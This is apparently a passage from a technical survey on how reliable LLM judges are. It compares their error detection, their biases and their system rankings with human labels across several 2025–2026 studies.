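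Planted errors allow a cleaner comparison, and the share each judge caught was 5 to 9 points higher in Gemini's answers than in GPT-5.4's. With more than half of the answers ungrounded, a 7-point gap would lower the share of Gemini's answers judged grounded by about 4 points relative to GPT-5.4's. Some of the gap could be chance or mislabelling, since three of the nine apparent misses the reviewer checked were labelling mistakes. Self-preference doesn't explain the gap, because Selvam and Ghosh found on the same answers that judges caught planted errors in their own answers about as often as the other judges did (a difference of −0.5 points, with an interval of −2.7 to +1.7).

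*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) likewise finds no self-preference but large disagreements over one model. GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3-235B's summaries a win rate 13 to 16 points above the consensus of the other judges, while GPT-OSS-120b gave them one 10 to 15 points below. At least one of the two judges must be wrong about Qwen, and a check for self-preference alone would not have detected the error.

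A lower F1 on some models is weaker evidence that a detector has higher error rates on them, because F1 also depends on the share of responses that are ungrounded. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests a detector that uses another model's internal activity to find ungrounded text. Its F1 was 0.76 overall, where 35% of responses were ungrounded, but 0.40 on two models where about 10% were. If the detector's precision and recall were equal in the full data, the lower share of ungrounded responses would reduce F1 to about 0.53 with no change in error rates.

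### Rankings that hold, and rankings that don't

Judges can still rank systems well when they often disagree with people on individual verdicts. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with human annotators on answers with citations from 45 systems. For each sentence, both labelled whether the first cited passage gave full, partial or no support. When people labelled without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, they agreed with it on only 56% of the sentences. GPT-4o was more lenient, labelling 18% of the sentences "no support", while people gave that label to 35%.

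The two rankings of the 45 systems were nevertheless similar, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.79 means that they disagreed on roughly one pair in ten. Some of those disagreements may be human mistakes. Another person who re-read a sample of the disputed sentences agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of them and with the original annotator on 31%. Thakur and colleagues provide good evidence that one lenient judge can rank a large and varied set of systems. A developer choosing between two close systems can be less confident in the judge's ranking, because the pairs ordered differently are more likely to be close ones.

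*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found much less stable rankings on a different task. Five judges chose the better of two chatbot answers in 4,000 comparisons between nine systems, and a user had already voted on each comparison. Disagreement was to be expected, because preference depends more on taste than grounding does. Kendall's tau with the users' ranking was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. The first two judges therefore each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the users, while GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently.

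More verdicts would not have fixed Luna's ranking, because Luna favored Anthropic's systems much more than users did, and comparing more answers does not reduce that kind of error. Users had a clear favorite in 23 pairs of systems, and in 16 of those pairs Luna could not reliably match the users' choice even with 100 verdicts.

Han and Kim also tested a common safeguard: accepting a result only if a judge from another company confirms it. Requiring Haiku to confirm Luna's results removed most of the wrong ones, and seven of the eight confirmed results were right, but this left 15 of the 23 pairs without a result. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong, and a developer could not have identified that pair without human labels.
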